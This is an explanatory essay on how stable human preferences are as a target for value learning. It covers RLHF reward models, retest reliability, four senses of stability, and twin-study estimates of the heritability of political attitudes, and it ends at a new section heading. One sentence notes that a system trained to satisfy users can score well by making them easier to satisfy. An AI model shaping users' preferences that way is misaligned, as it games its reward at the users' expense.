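# How stable human preferences are as a target for value learning, and what twin studies show

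## What value learning assumes about human preferences

Value learning is a family of methods for inferring what people want from evidence such as their choices, ratings and speech, so that an AI system can act on those wants. Its best-known form is reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), which AI companies use to shape how chatbots answer. People compare pairs of answers, and a second program, the reward model, learns from those comparisons to score answers by how much people are likely to prefer them. The company then trains the chatbot to produce answers that score well.

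A preference here is a disposition to rank or choose some options over others. This includes political attitudes, moral judgements and tastes in music as well as a liking for short emails. It matters whether preferences are stable because companies collect preference comparisons, train a system on them and deploy it later, often among people who took no part in the collection. Carroll, Foote and colleagues (2024), in *AI Alignment with Changing and Influenceable Reward Functions*, argue that existing methods unrealistically assume static preferences, and that people's preferences change, possibly in part through interacting with AI systems.

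### From comparisons to a score

In *Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences*, Christiano, Leike and colleagues (2017) trained simulated robots and game-playing programs on goals that are hard to write as a formula, such as doing a backflip. They showed people two video clips of the program's behaviour, each a second or two long, and asked which was better. People could also call the clips equal or decline to compare them. A neural network learned to give the preferred clips higher scores, and the program learned by trial and error to maximise the predicted score. Contractors typically took three to five seconds per comparison, and about an hour of feedback was enough to teach the backflip.

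A rule has to connect choices to scores. The usual one is the Bradley–Terry model, a statistical model of paired comparisons from 1952:

P(A over B) = 1 / (1 + exp(−(rA − rB)))

Here rA and rB are the scores of the two options, and exp(x) is e (about 2.718) raised to the power x. If the scores are equal, exp(0) is 1, and the person picks A half the time. If A scores 1 higher, exp(−1) is about 0.37, and 1/(1 + 0.37) is about 0.73, so the person picks A about 73% of the time. A gap of 2 gives 88%, and a gap of 3 gives 95%. Christiano and colleagues compare this to Elo ratings in chess, where the difference between two players' points predicts how often one beats the other.

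The model's predictions depend only on the difference between two scores, so scores of 5 and 4 predict the same choices as scores of 105 and 104. For this reason, *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2026), a statistical account of the method, restricts the meaning of a learned reward to the comparisons and rankings it implies. Fitting the model means finding the scores that make the recorded choices as probable as possible, which *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026), a text on the theory of deep learning, describes as logistic regression on reward differences.

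The formula allows for inconsistency. A person with a gap of 1 in favour of A still chooses B about 27% of the time, and Christiano and colleagues also assumed that one answer in ten is purely random. But rA does not vary with time, so the fit attributes every inconsistency to chance variation around a fixed gap.

### A preference held at neither time

Suppose a user chooses between blunt and gentle answers 200 times over a year. For the first 100 choices, she prefers blunt answers by a gap of 1 and picks them about 73 times. Then she changes jobs or loses a parent, and for the next 100 she prefers gentle answers by a gap of 1 and picks blunt ones about 27 times. Over the whole year, she picks blunt answers about 100 times out of 200, which corresponds to a gap of 0.

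The fitted model therefore describes someone who doesn't care how blunt the answer is, even though the user cared equally strongly all year. A second user who really was indifferent from January to December would produce the same total. If nobody kept the dates, more data of the same kind would only make the zero look more certain, and no amount of it would distinguish the two users.

The result also depends on when her choices were collected. If she made 150 of her 200 choices before the change and 50 after it, she would have picked A about 123 times, or 62%, and the fitted gap would be 0.47 in favour of bluntness, which is a weaker version of a view she no longer holds.

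Son, Bankes and colleagues (2024) argue in *Right Now, Wrong Then* that standard methods generally treat changes in preference over time as label noise. They instead make the score depend on time and weight recent choices more heavily. Their experiments simulated the drift, partly by switching between the reward models that produced the labels, so the results show that a method can cope with drift when it occurs, but not how much real people's preferences drift.

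Pooling can hide differences between two people just as it can between two halves of a year. If one person prefers A by 1 and the other prefers B by 1, the pooled gap is again 0, which describes neither of them. *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning For Economics* (2026) concludes that pooling many people's comparisons yields a single score that depends on whom the company sampled and how it fitted the model, not a neutral "human preference".

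### What lies behind a choice

Researchers in this area often use different words for what people want interchangeably. *Toward a Theory of Value in AI Alignment*, a review of 94 papers on aligning AI with human values, found that most never define values and use "preferences" as a stand-in. In *Beyond Preferences in AI Alignment*, Zhi-Xuan, Carroll and colleagues (2024) dispute that preferences adequately represent human values.

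Values, attitudes, tastes and preferences differ, as one traveller's case shows. Maria believes that people owe something to the generations after them, which is a value. She disapproves of short flights, which is an attitude, and likes mountains more than beaches, which is a taste. She also has a preference between two options: offered a night train or a plane to Innsbruck at the same price, she would take the train. If the railway's website is down when she tries to book and she books the plane instead, a system that learns from bookings will record the plane, even though she prefers the train.

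Preferences and values can change separately. A bad night in a sleeping car might reverse her preference for the train without changing her value. Leijen, van Herk and Bardi (2022), in *Individual and generational value change in an adult population*, describe values as abstract ideals that guide a life, and expect them to change less with circumstances than attitudes do. Several of the classic definitions of attitudes that Erber, Hodges and Wilson collect in a chapter on attitude stability include the word "enduring". If attitudes are enduring by definition, an opinion that fades was never an attitude, and the claim that attitudes are stable is not an empirical finding.

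People's choices sometimes reflect little or no underlying preference. Ghafouri, Choi and colleagues (2026), in *RLHF May Not Reflect Genuine Preferences*, list three assumptions behind RLHF: that the person has a preference about the answer, that the task captures it, and that combining many people's responses recovers a true signal. They looked at PRISM, a dataset in which people scored chatbot answers from 0 to 100. One person scored the same exchange, a "Hello" and a polite greeting in return, as 10, 50 and 100, and it is hard to believe these scores reflect a preference. Another scored the same neutral reply about whether Kanye West is a good role model 87 one time and 54 another. Ghafouri and colleagues think this person formed a judgement on the spot each time, since the reply can look balanced or evasive depending on what comes to mind.

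Ghafouri and colleagues chose those cases because they were inconsistent, so the cases don't show how common the problem is. A better guide is that the two scores differed by 15 points or more in about 20% of the near-identical pairs scored by the same person. Ghafouri and colleagues accept that people probably have stable preferences when one answer is clearly better than the other. They worry about contested matters such as harm or political neutrality, where learned preferences matter most.

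### Four meanings of "stable"

Researchers use "stable" for at least four properties, and a preference can have one without another.

- **Rank-order stability**: people keep their positions relative to one another. If Jack cares more about tradition than Jane does now, he still does in ten years.
- **Mean-level stability**: the average of the group stays where it was.
- **Within-person stability**: one person's own preference, or her own ordering of the options, lasts.
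- **Resistance to intervention**: the preference stays put when something specific pushes on it, such as an argument, an advertisement or a chatbot.

Imagine four people who rate their support for a carbon tax from 0 to 10, and three ways the next ten years might go.

| | Ann | Ben | Cal | Dee | Average | Order, lowest to highest |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Start | 2 | 4 | 6 | 8 | 5 | Ann, Ben, Cal, Dee |
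| Everyone warms to the tax | 4 | 6 | 8 | 10 | 7 | same |
| The four trade places | 8 | 6 | 4 | 2 | 5 | reversed |
| The two ends move apart | 1 | 4 | 6 | 9 | 5 | same |

When everyone comes to favor the tax more, rank-order stability is perfect even though every person has changed their mind. When the four trade places, the average stays the same, so a pollster who tracks only the average would report no change. When Ann and Dee, at the two ends, move further apart, both the average and the order stay the same even though their views have changed. *On the Stability of Psychological Measures* (Saunders, 1954) listed changes in average, ranking and spread as separate signs of instability.

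Suppose that nobody's rating changes for ten years, so the ratings pass every test in the table. Then a leaflet arrives and all four drop by two points. The opinions had lasted because nothing had challenged them. The opposite also happens. Ben's opinion stays the same through a dozen campaigns, but after he has children, he slowly comes to support the tax over the following decade. Eaton, Majka and Visser (2008) argue from a wide range of evidence that outcomes such as persistence over time and resistance to change are separable, with different causes and psychological processes. A long record of persistence is therefore weak evidence of resistance, particularly to a kind of pressure that did not exist while researchers were keeping the record.

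The word "stable" is most easily misunderstood between disciplines. As Schildberg-Hörisch (2018) points out in *Are Risk Preferences Stable?*, psychologists call a trait stable when people largely keep their rank, even if their levels change. For example, Americans' confidence in banks fell sharply between 2006 and 2010, but the more trusting people mostly remained more trusting than others. Hout and Hastings (2012), in *Reliability and Stability Estimates for the GSS Core Items*, followed 821 people through three rounds of the General Social Survey, a long-running survey of American households. The share with "hardly any" confidence in the people running banks and financial institutions rose from 15% in 2006 to 42% in 2010. Yet the rank-order coefficient, corrected for noise, averaged 0.72 from one round to the next, on a scale where 1 means that nobody changed places.

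### Noise that looks like change

The usual evidence on stability is a retest correlation. Researchers ask the same people the same question twice and compute how closely the two sets of answers line up, from 0 for no relation to 1 for a perfect match. A low figure could mean that people changed. It could also mean that the question is a poor instrument, because people misread it, guess or answer in a passing mood. Reliability is the share of the observed differences between people that reflects real differences and not error of this kind. Roughly:

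observed retest correlation ≈ reliability × true stability

With a reliability of 0.70 and a true stability of 0.80, the observed correlation is 0.70 × 0.80 = 0.56. Treating 0.56 as the true stability would greatly exaggerate how much people had changed rank. The observed correlation would have been only 0.70 even if nobody had changed.

Two rounds of questions can't separate the two factors, but three can, under some assumptions. The sociologist David Heise published the method in 1969. It works because noise lowers the correlation between two rounds by the same factor however long the gap, while the effect of real change accumulates. With the numbers above and a third round, neighbouring rounds correlate at 0.56, and the first and third correlate at 0.70 × 0.80 × 0.80, or about 0.45. Multiplying the two neighbouring correlations and dividing by the correlation between the first and third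 rounds gives 0.70, the reliability. The method requires that errors in different rounds be unrelated and that the question be equally reliable each time. Respondents who remember their earlier answers violate the first condition, which makes the question look more reliable than it is.

Hout and Hastings applied this method to the General Social Survey and found a median reliability of 0.92 for questions of fact and 0.66 for attitudes. After they corrected for unreliability, very few of the belief and value questions had a two-year stability below 0.80, so much of the apparent change in answers was measurement error.

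The same pattern appears over a longer period in the Dutch panel that Leijen and colleagues studied. They followed 1,599 people from 2008 to 2020 and asked how important various values were to them. From one round to the next, one to three years apart, rank-order correlations averaged about 0.53. If real change were the only reason these correlations fell below 1, and it kept accumulating at the same rate, the correlation after six such steps would be about 0.02. The correlation across the full twelve years was 0.44. A reliability of about 0.55 and a true twelve-year stability of about 0.80 would fit both observed correlations. These are rough estimates from the published averages and treat the gaps between rounds as equal, but it's hard to see how change alone could produce these correlations.

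Preferences inferred from people's choices can be measured less reliably than preferences people report themselves. *A systematic review and meta-analyses of the temporal stability and convergent validity* (Bagaïni, Liu and colleagues, 2025) pooled data on 358 measures of willingness to take risks. Reliability averaged 0.61 when people described their own willingness and 0.25 when researchers inferred it from behaviour in tasks such as choosing between lotteries. A measure with a reliability of 0.25 would show a retest correlation of only 0.25 even if nobody's preferences changed. This is a concern for value learning, which often relies on choices, although choosing between lotteries is very different from comparing two chatbot answers.

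*Memory-Aware Reward Modeling* (2026) provides some direct evidence on how stable people's preferences between chatbot answers are. Ten people returned after three days to repeat 75 comparisons between answers to their own questions. They favoured the same answer 68% of the time. The rate was 74% where they had first called it much better and 59% where they had called it slightly better. Under the Bradley–Terry model, a person whose preference never changes might still pick her favoured answer only 80% of the time. She would then agree with her own earlier choice with probability 0.8² + 0.2², which is 0.68. Ties and differences between questions complicate the calculation, but this much disagreement can occur without any change in preference.

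Some reversals have reasons, though. In *DRACULA*, Balepur, Hamada and colleagues (2026) had researchers choose what an AI research assistant should do for them, then asked 18 of them to choose again for the same queries five months later. The match between old and new choices scored 0.67, where 1 is perfect and coin-flipping gets about 0.5, and individuals ranged from 0.43 to 0.95. One participant first wanted a report to open with definitions of fall detection because they suited the audience, but the second time turned them down because the participant already knew what a fall is. The reader of the report had changed, which explains the reversal better than error or a change of taste does. In a larger-scale example, Hout and Hastings report that answers about confidence in the executive branch were virtually uncorrelated between 2006 and 2010, because an election in between had replaced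 the people running it.

Averaging many answers reduces the random error in a learner's estimate of preferences, but it does not correct for drift. Collecting answers over a longer period to get more of them gives the preferences more time to change.

### Which stability each use needs

A service that recommends a film for tonight needs the viewer's preference to last only from the most recent evidence until this evening, and it needs that evidence to be reliable enough to show what she prefers. If the service knows nothing about her and relies on a model built from other people's choices, it also needs mean-level stability, because if the average has moved, its predictions will be wrong for nearly everybody. Rank-order stability hardly helps. In the case where everyone came to like the carbon tax more, the ranks stayed the same, but a model fitted at the start would have been two points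 wrong about all four people. Rank-order stability matters when a system has to sort people, for instance to decide which customers should get the one available discount.

An assistant that stays with someone for years needs that person's preferences to remain stable over those years, or a way to notice when they haven't. Carroll and colleagues imagine Alice, who asks her assistant to help her eat well and to refuse any later request for unhealthy food. Later, she tells it to ignore that request and order fast food. Population statistics don't settle what the assistant should do. If it sticks to the first instruction, it may hold her to a preference she has outgrown, a problem known as lock-in. If it always follows the latest instruction, her original request was pointless.

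People's immediate feedback can be premature, and they may revise it within days. In *Stayin' Aligned Over Time*, Gebreegziabher, Chen and colleagues (2026) asked eight people to rate chatbot conversations immediately and again after a related event, such as a booking confirmation arriving by email. Across 71 follow-ups, most of the revised trust ratings went down, which participants attributed to checking other sources and revisiting their options. The sample is tiny, but the finding is plausible. It concerns what people learned about the answers more than any change in what they wanted.

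A system that influences its user needs the user's preferences to withstand that influence, and how long they lasted before the system arrived is a poor guide to whether they will. In an experiment in *LLMs as Oracles* (2026), people who asked a chatbot to tell them what to think or do shifted their decisions more than people who did not (1.16 points against 0.89), though they chose to ask and may have been less decided to begin with. A system trained to satisfy its users can also score well by making them easier to satisfy.

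How stable are people's political, moral and aesthetic preferences in each of these four senses, and is that stable enough for a system that learns from them and may also change them? Twin studies estimate heritability, the share of the differences between people in a population that is statistically attributable to genetic differences. Because heritability concerns why people differ, we first need to settle whether a high estimate is any evidence that one person's preferences will last or withstand pressure.

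## What heritability measures

If support for a carbon tax has a heritability of 40%, genetic differences account for 40% of the variance in that support. Variance measures how widely a group's scores spread around their average, so the figure doesn't mean that 40% of one person's support came from their genes and the rest from their upbringing.

### Two kinds of twins

Researchers usually estimate heritability with the classical twin design, which compares identical and fraternal twins. Identical twins develop from one fertilised egg and have essentially the same genes. Fraternal twins develop from two eggs and, like any full siblings, share on average about half of the genes that vary between people. Both kinds usually grow up in one home at the same age, so if identical twins are more alike in some preference than fraternal twins are, researchers attribute the extra similarity to genes.

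They put the same question to both members of many pairs and correlate the answers, once for identical (monozygotic) twins, which gives rMZ, and once for fraternal (dizygotic) twins, which gives rDZ. They then divide the variance into three parts:

- **A**, additive genetic effects.
- **C**, the shared or "common" environment, which makes twins raised together more alike apart from genes.
- **E**, the nonshared environment, which makes them differ.

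Identical twins have all of A and all of C in common, so rMZ = A + C. Fraternal twins have half of A and all of C in common, so rDZ = A/2 + C. Subtracting the second equation from the first leaves A/2, and the rest follows:

A = 2(rMZ − rDZ)

C = 2rDZ − rMZ

E = 1 − rMZ

Suppose the correlations are 0.60 for identical twins and 0.40 for fraternal twins. Then A is 2 × 0.20, or 40% of the variance, C is 0.80 − 0.60, or 20%, and E is the remaining 40%. Most researchers now fit statistical models instead of using the formulas directly, but *Ace in the Hole*, a manuscript on twin studies in political science, points out that the logic is the same. Because the formula for A doubles the gap between the correlations, an error of 0.05 in that gap shifts the genetic share by ten percentage points.

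E covers everything that makes identical twins differ, including measurement error. If the question has a reliability of 0.80, then E's 40% of the variance is half measurement error and half nonshared environment. To get shares of the reliable variance alone, researchers divide both twin correlations by 0.80, which gives 0.75 and 0.50. The shares are then 50% genetic, 25% shared environment and 25% nonshared environment.

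*Not by Twins Alone* (Hatemi, Hibbing and colleagues, 2010) separated out error in this way for attitudes recorded in a 1986 survey of about 30,000 Virginia twins and their relatives. Some of the twins, all aged 50 or over, answered the same questions again about two years later. Among men, error made up 14% of the variance in attitudes to school prayer and 53% for property taxes. But real changes of mind during those two years also counted as error. The corrected figures therefore describe the part of an attitude that lasted two years, so citing them as evidence that attitudes last would be circular. The older twins' answers may also have been steadier than those of the younger adults in the sample.

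### What the formulas assume

Two correlations can't settle much by themselves, so the design depends on four assumptions.

Twin studies assume **equal environments**, meaning that the surroundings that shape a preference are no more alike for identical twins than for fraternal twins. If parents, friends or the twins themselves make identical twins more alike, the studies overestimate the genetic share and underestimate the shared-environment share.

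Twin studies assume random mating, meaning that parents are no more alike in the relevant genes than two strangers. Fraternal twins share half of those genes only if this is true. When people with similar politics marry, and their politics partly reflect their genes, their fraternal twins share more than half. Identical twins still share all of them, so the genetic difference between the two kinds of twins shrinks, and the estimate of genetic influence comes out too low and that of shared environment too high. The assumption fails badly for politics. In the Virginia data, spouses correlated at 0.65 on an index of liberal and conservative attitudes, compared with 0.23 for height and almost zero for extraversion.

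The formulas assume that genetic effects are additive, meaning that each gene variant adds its own amount to the trait regardless of a person's other variants. But some variants matter only in combination. Identical twins share all of these combinations, while fraternal twins share at most about a quarter of their effects (Coventry and Keller, 2005). This widens the gap in similarity between identical and fraternal twins, so the formulas overestimate the genetic share and underestimate the shared environment's.

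The twin formulas assume **no gene-environment correlation**. In an example from Hatemi and colleagues, liberal parents pass on liberal leanings and also fill the house with public radio. Keller (2022), in *Extended Twin Family Designs*, points out that this correlation makes all the siblings in a family more alike by the same amount, whether or not they are identical twins. The formulas therefore count it as shared environment and miss some of what the parents' genes contributed. If instead a liberal daughter chooses Berkeley and becomes more liberal there, her identical twin may well choose similarly. The formulas would count the result as genetic, although the university contributed to it. Hatemi and colleagues warn that self-chosen surroundings can bias the genetic estimate in either direction.

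The table keeps the correlations at 0.60 and 0.40 and gives the true shares if one assumption fails by a modest amount.

| What goes wrong | True genetic share | True shared environment |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 40% | 20% |
| Similar treatment adds 0.05 to the identical twins' correlation | 30% | 25% |
| Fraternal twins share 60% of the relevant genes, because their parents are alike | 50% | 10% |
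| Combinations of genes account for 10% of the variance | 35%, of which 25% is additive | 25% |
| Parents' genes and the home they provide overlap, which adds 10% | 40%, plus the overlap | 10% |

For political attitudes, similar treatment and similar spouses would push the estimate in opposite directions, and twins alone can't reveal which effect is larger.

### Adding parents and siblings

Other relatives can provide some of the missing information. In a nuclear twin family design, researchers also question the twins' parents. The correlation between mothers and fathers shows how alike couples are, so researchers don't have to assume that it is zero. The correlation between parents and children helps to separate the effects of genes from those of habits that children pick up at home.

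Keller, Medland and Duncan (2009) explain in *Are Extended Twin Family Designs Worth the Trouble?* why researchers still have to make one guess. Researchers want to estimate four things: additive genetic effects, nonadditive genetic effects, the environment that only siblings share, and the environment that parents pass on. They have only three correlations to work with, so they must assume that one of the four is zero. They also assume that spouses chose each other for the trait itself and not, for example, because they attended the same church.

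Comparing fraternal twins with ordinary siblings is one way to check the equal environments assumption. Fraternal twins are no more closely related than other full siblings, so if they are more alike in their politics, the cause must be growing up as twins, with the same classmates and birthday. Hatemi and colleagues used data on 9,727 pairs of nontwin siblings to run 56 tests for such an effect, with separate tests for men and women. Six were statistically significant. They conclude that this disconfirms the critics' charge. The result does count against a large effect of being a twin, but the comparison would miss the effect of a closeness found only between identical twins, because that would not make fraternal twins more alike than other siblings.

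Coventry and Keller compared twin-only estimates with extended-family estimates for 17 traits, from height to conservatism. The twin-only estimates of the additive genetic share were 63% higher on average, but those of the total genetic share were only 18% higher (39% of the variance against 33%). For conservatism in men, adding other relatives reduced the estimated effect of the shared environment from 17% of the variance to 2%, because researchers could then attribute the resemblance between siblings to their parents' choice of each other. Keller and colleagues also simulated populations with known true values. The typical error in the additive share averaged 0.14 with twins alone, 0.07 with parents added and about 0.05 with siblings, spouses and children as well. Twin-only studies therefore estimate the total effect of genes fairly well but the effect of the family home poorly.

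### The equal-environments dispute

The fiercest criticism concerns the equal environments assumption. In *Twin Studies of Political Behavior*, Beckwith and Morris (2008) questioned the assumptions behind twin research on ideology and argued that molecular genetics had largely replaced the method. The political scientist Evan Charney objected that twin researchers treated American liberalism and conservatism as universal, and later argued that findings in biology undermine every assumption of the design.

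*The Use of the Classical Twin Method* (Joseph, 2013), which rejects twin research entirely, collects decades of evidence that identical twins are unusually close. In a 1954 British study, 47% of identical pairs were very closely attached, compared with 15% of fraternal pairs. In a 1967 Norwegian study, 65% of identical pairs and 17% of fraternal pairs were extremely close. Joseph argues that twins who want to be alike may well end up supporting the same political party.

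Defenders of the equal environments assumption reply that only surroundings relevant to the trait can bias the estimate. Joseph objects that twin researchers originally assumed equal environments without qualification and narrowed the definition in the 1960s, after the evidence went against them. The narrower definition is still the right one, because sharing a bedroom doesn't bias an estimate for voting unless it affects how people vote. But adopting that definition doesn't show that the assumption holds.

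Another common reply is that identical twins receive similar treatment because their genes make them behave similarly, so the effect is genetic. Joseph calls this circular, because it assumes the genetic influence that the twin study is supposed to establish. He adds that identical twins who both inherit a liking for tennis will both tend to get tennis elbow, with no gene for tennis elbow involved. Even if we accept the defenders' reply and count the heritability of tennis elbow as real, that heritability would disappear if everyone stopped playing tennis.

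Some families are wrong about whether their twins are identical or fraternal. If identical twins were alike because of how they were treated, the family's belief should predict their resemblance. Hatemi and colleagues cite studies of other traits in which the twins' actual type, established from blood samples, consistently predicted resemblance better than the family's belief did. They also cite a study that followed twins from age 8 to 18 and found identical pairs no more alike in their politics than fraternal pairs. The difference appeared after the twins had left home. Childhood treatment does not easily explain this timing, but identical twins staying closer as adults could.

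Smith, Alford and colleagues (2012) tested the objection directly in *Biology, Ideology, and Epistemology*. According to Joseph's account of their data, 596 pairs of Minnesota twins answered 28 political items and reported how much of their lives they had shared. Among pairs who had always shared a bedroom, the correlation was 0.67 for identical twins and 0.48 for fraternal twins. Among pairs who had always or usually had the same friends, it was 0.67 and 0.46. The formula gives a genetic share of about 40% in both groups, so bedrooms and friends can't explain the whole gap between identical and fraternal twins. Shared experience did seem to matter for fraternal twins, because those who had not always shared a bedroom correlated at only 0.17, though there were just 41 such pairs.

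Smith and colleagues found little support for a purely environmental explanation of why identical twins are more alike than fraternal twins, but accepted that the results for fraternal twins were a reason for some caution about heritability estimates. Joseph responds that the method fails unless environment explains virtually none of this gap. That standard is too strict, since a partly environmental gap inflates an estimate but doesn't make it worthless. Joseph argues more convincingly that questions about bedrooms and friends don't capture how hard twins try to be alike. Another test on Minnesota twins, *Do heritability estimates of political phenotypes suffer from an equal environment assumption violation?* (2012), found violations for some political items and not others, with no obvious reason for the pattern.

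Shultziner (2013), in *Genes and Politics*, argues instead that identical twins are more alike because the same conditions affect them in more similar ways, while the content of their views depends entirely on those conditions. Verhulst and Hatemi (2013), in *Gene-Environment Interplay in Twin Models*, reply that Shultziner misunderstands twin research and wrongly thinks its practitioners overlook such effects. This dispute hardly matters for the question of stability, because if genes affect how people respond to their surroundings, heritability can be genuine and people's views can still follow the surroundings.

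### Estimates from DNA

Researchers can also study DNA directly instead of comparing two kinds of twins. In a genome-wide association study, they check a very large number of places where people's DNA differs and see which differences go with a trait. Feldman and Ramachandran (2018), in *Missing compared to what?*, report that for every trait studied by then, including economic and political preferences, the DNA differences explained less of the variance than family studies had suggested, and usually far less. Geneticists call this shortfall "missing heritability".

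The gap is clearest for intelligence, which geneticists had studied in much larger samples. Twin studies put its heritability at 54%. A study of 78,308 people put the share due to the measured DNA differences at 20%. When the researchers used those differences to predict the scores of new people, they explained only 2% to 5% of the variance.

Part of the shortfall may come from DNA differences that are too rare, or have effects too small, for these studies to detect. Feldman and Ramachandran suspect that the family estimates were too high, because habits that parents pass to children can look like genetic inheritance. One research group once estimated the heritability of IQ at 0.75, but later put it at 0.31, with 0.42 for cultural inheritance. This explanation may fit politics less well. When Hatemi and colleagues included cultural inheritance in their model, it accounted for 11% of the variance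 or less, and usually under 5%, in every attitude except party identification.

Comparisons within families avoid several of these problems. Full siblings share half of their variable genes on average, but by chance some pairs share more and some less. Researchers can measure how much DNA each pair shares and test whether pairs who share more are also more alike. Visscher and colleagues did this for height in 2006, without using identical twins, and Hatemi and colleagues report that the result was close to the usual twin estimate. This is good evidence that the twin method can work, but it is weaker evidence about politics, because identical twins can copy each other's votes and can't influence each other's height in the same way.

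The effects of single genes on preferences are so small that they are hard to find. Joseph quotes a team of geneticists who concluded in 2012 that research on political and economic traits might need impractically large samples. Most earlier reports of specific genes for political behaviour had failed to replicate.

### Does heritable mean stable?

People seldom spell out the inference from "heritable" to "stable". It would go something like this:

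1. Genetic differences explain much of why people differ in a preference.
2. A person's genes stay the same for life.
3. So a large part of her preference stays the same for life.
4. So the preference will last and will resist pressure.

The twin evidence supports the first claim, with the reservations above, and the second is true enough for this purpose. The third doesn't follow from them, because the same genes can have different effects at different ages and in different surroundings. The twins whose politics diverged only after they left home had the same genes at 12 as at 25. Twin studies also find that attitudes to nuclear power and school busing are heritable, though both issues are too recent for genes specific to them to have evolved. Hatemi and colleagues suggest that genes influence broader dispositions, such as sensitivity to threats from outside the group, and that culture connects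 these dispositions to current issues. When the framing of an issue changes, the same disposition can lead to a different opinion.

The fourth claim could be false even if the genetic contribution to everyone's preference did stay fixed. Suppose support for a policy averages 50 on a 100-point scale, with a standard deviation (a typical distance from the average) of 10 points. A campaign then raises everyone's support by 10 points, a full standard deviation, so a pair of twins at 45 and 55 moves to 55 and 65. A correlation depends only on where people stand relative to the average, and everyone is as far from the new average as they were from the old one. Both twin correlations therefore stay the same, and the heritability is still 40%.

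Heritability doesn't imply rank-order stability either. Suppose everyone switches sides, so that a person 10 points above the average is now 10 points below it. Twins who were both high are now both low. The twin correlations and the heritability are the same as before, but the rank order has completely reversed. This is an extreme case, but something like it could happen when an issue moves from one party to another. Two separate heritability estimates of 40%, ten years apart, would not be enough to show whether genes help people keep their places in the ranking. To find that out, researchers have to question the same twins at least twice and compare one twin's earlier answers with the other's later ones.

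A preference can also be barely heritable and still last for life. In a hypothetical town, children take up their parents' football club and never give it up. Identical and fraternal twins both correlate at 0.90, so the genetic share is 2 × (0.90 − 0.90), or zero. The shared environment accounts for 90% of the variance, but it would still be very hard to persuade anyone to change clubs.

A more basic reason not to read much into a high estimate is that nearly everything about people is heritable to some degree. Feldman and Ramachandran describe a 2015 analysis of almost 18,000 traits in which heritability averaged 49%. Body mass index is among the more heritable traits, at 60% or more in the estimates Coventry and Keller collected, yet people in many countries have become much heavier within a few decades. Turkheimer (2016), in *Reply to Plomin et al. (2016)*, notes that general findings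 of genetic influence have replicated well, but more specific claims about what genes do have not. He writes that "influence" here means causing something in ways nobody yet understands.

Heritability limits how much the existing differences in people's surroundings can matter. In the simplest model, with no measurement error, a heritability of 40% leaves 60% of the variance to the environment. The standard deviation is the square root of the variance, so someone whose surroundings are one standard deviation more favourable to a policy than average would be 0.77 standard deviations more supportive of it. At a heritability of 80%, the figure would still be 0.45, which is large compared with the effects of most attempts to persuade people. These figures cover only the surroundings that people already had. Feldman and Ramachandran argue that heritability, whether 5% or 95%, is uninformative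 about whether a deliberate intervention would work.

### The surroundings in the sample

Every heritability estimate depends on who was in the study and how they lived. If every child attended the same school, schooling could not explain differences between them, and heritability would be higher for that reason alone. Genes can also matter more in some conditions than in others. Feldman and Ramachandran cite a review that found that cognitive ability was less heritable among poor Americans than among richer ones.

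Political knowledge seems to make a similar difference. Marginal Revolution's *How the heritability of politics works?* (2022) quotes estimates by Nathan Kalmoe and Martin Johnson from Minnesota twins that put the heritability of conservatism at 74% among the best-informed fifth of the public, 57% overall and 29% in the less-informed half. The blog suggests that people may inherit values but need education to learn where those values belong on the political spectrum. If so, teaching people about politics could raise heritability by changing what they think.

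The Virginia twins answered their questionnaires in 1986, before people turned to AI chatbots for advice. An influence that nobody in a sample has encountered adds nothing to its variance, so the heritability estimates can't show how strongly AI systems would affect preferences. New twin studies might not show this either. If AI systems moved everyone's views by the same amount, heritability would not change. If they moved some people and not others, for reasons unrelated to genes, it would fall. If they adapted to each user and strengthened that person's existing leanings, identical twins would get similar answers and their views would shift in the same direction. Heritability could then rise even while AI systems were changing people's preferences.

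## Political preferences in twin studies

Most estimates of the heritability of political views come from single surveys. Fewer researchers have gone back to the same twins years later to find out what keeps those views stable.

### Attitudes and party loyalty

In *Are Political Orientations Genetically Transmitted?* (2005), Alford, Funk and Hibbing used the Virginia twin survey to argue that political scientists should take genes seriously. The twins had answered yes, no or "?" to 28 short phrases, such as "death penalty", "school prayer" and "women's liberation". About 2,650 identical pairs and 1,750 same-sex fraternal pairs responded to a typical phrase. Alford and colleagues also added up each person's 28 answers into a conservatism score, and looked separately at which party the twins supported.

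| | Identical twins' correlation | Fraternal twins' correlation | Genetic | Shared environment | Nonshared environment |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Average of the 28 phrases | 0.47 | 0.31 | 32% | 16% | 53% |
| "School prayer" | 0.66 | 0.46 | 41% | 25% | 34% |
| "Abortion" | 0.64 | 0.52 | 25% | 39% | 36% |
| Conservatism score | 0.65 | 0.43 | 43% | 22% | 35% |
| Feelings about the two main parties | 0.48 | 0.32 | 31% | 17% | 52% |
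| Party affiliation | 0.55 | 0.48 | 14% | 41% | 45% |

Identical twins were more alike than fraternal twins on all 28 phrases. The genetic share ranged from 18% for "liberals" to 41% for "school prayer" and "property tax". Even with samples this large, each estimate could be off by about ten percentage points, so the exact ranking of the phrases isn't very reliable.

The conservatism score is more heritable than the answer to any single phrase, probably because adding up 28 answers averages out much of the random error. For the same reason, a person's general political leaning is easier to measure than her view on one issue.

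Party affiliation has a small genetic share and a large shared-environment share, nearly the opposite of the pattern for political attitudes. But the same twins' reactions to the words "Democrats" and "Republicans" were about as heritable as their other attitudes. Alford and colleagues had predicted the low heritability of affiliation from research on religion. Genes help explain how religious people are, but hardly explain whether they are Methodists, because children tend to join the group their parents belong to.

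They also use the contrast to defend the twin method, arguing that if it inflated heritability, it should do so for party affiliation too. This is a fair point against the idea that identical twins simply copy each other, since party affiliation is one of the easier things to copy. But it doesn't rule out a smaller bias that affects attitudes more than party labels.

Party affiliation also owes little to genes but may still last for decades. The twins and parents in the Virginia survey were 52 years old on average (Schwabe, Jonker and van den Berg, 2015, *Genes, Culture and Conservatism*). If the 41% estimate for shared environment is roughly right, something the twins had in common, probably their upbringing, still affected their party loyalty long after most had left home. Some of the 41% could instead come from parents choosing each other partly for their politics, since only 24 of 543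 couples supported opposing parties. But even in families where the parents differed at least slightly, the shared environment's share was almost twice the genetic share.

Similarity between spouses affects the estimates more for the conservatism score. When Alford and colleagues corrected for agreement between the twins' parents, the genetic share rose from 43% to 53% and the shared-environment share fell from 22% to 11%. They could make this correction for only 304 pairs of twins, so the corrected figures are much less precise than those in the table.

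### Other countries and adoptive families

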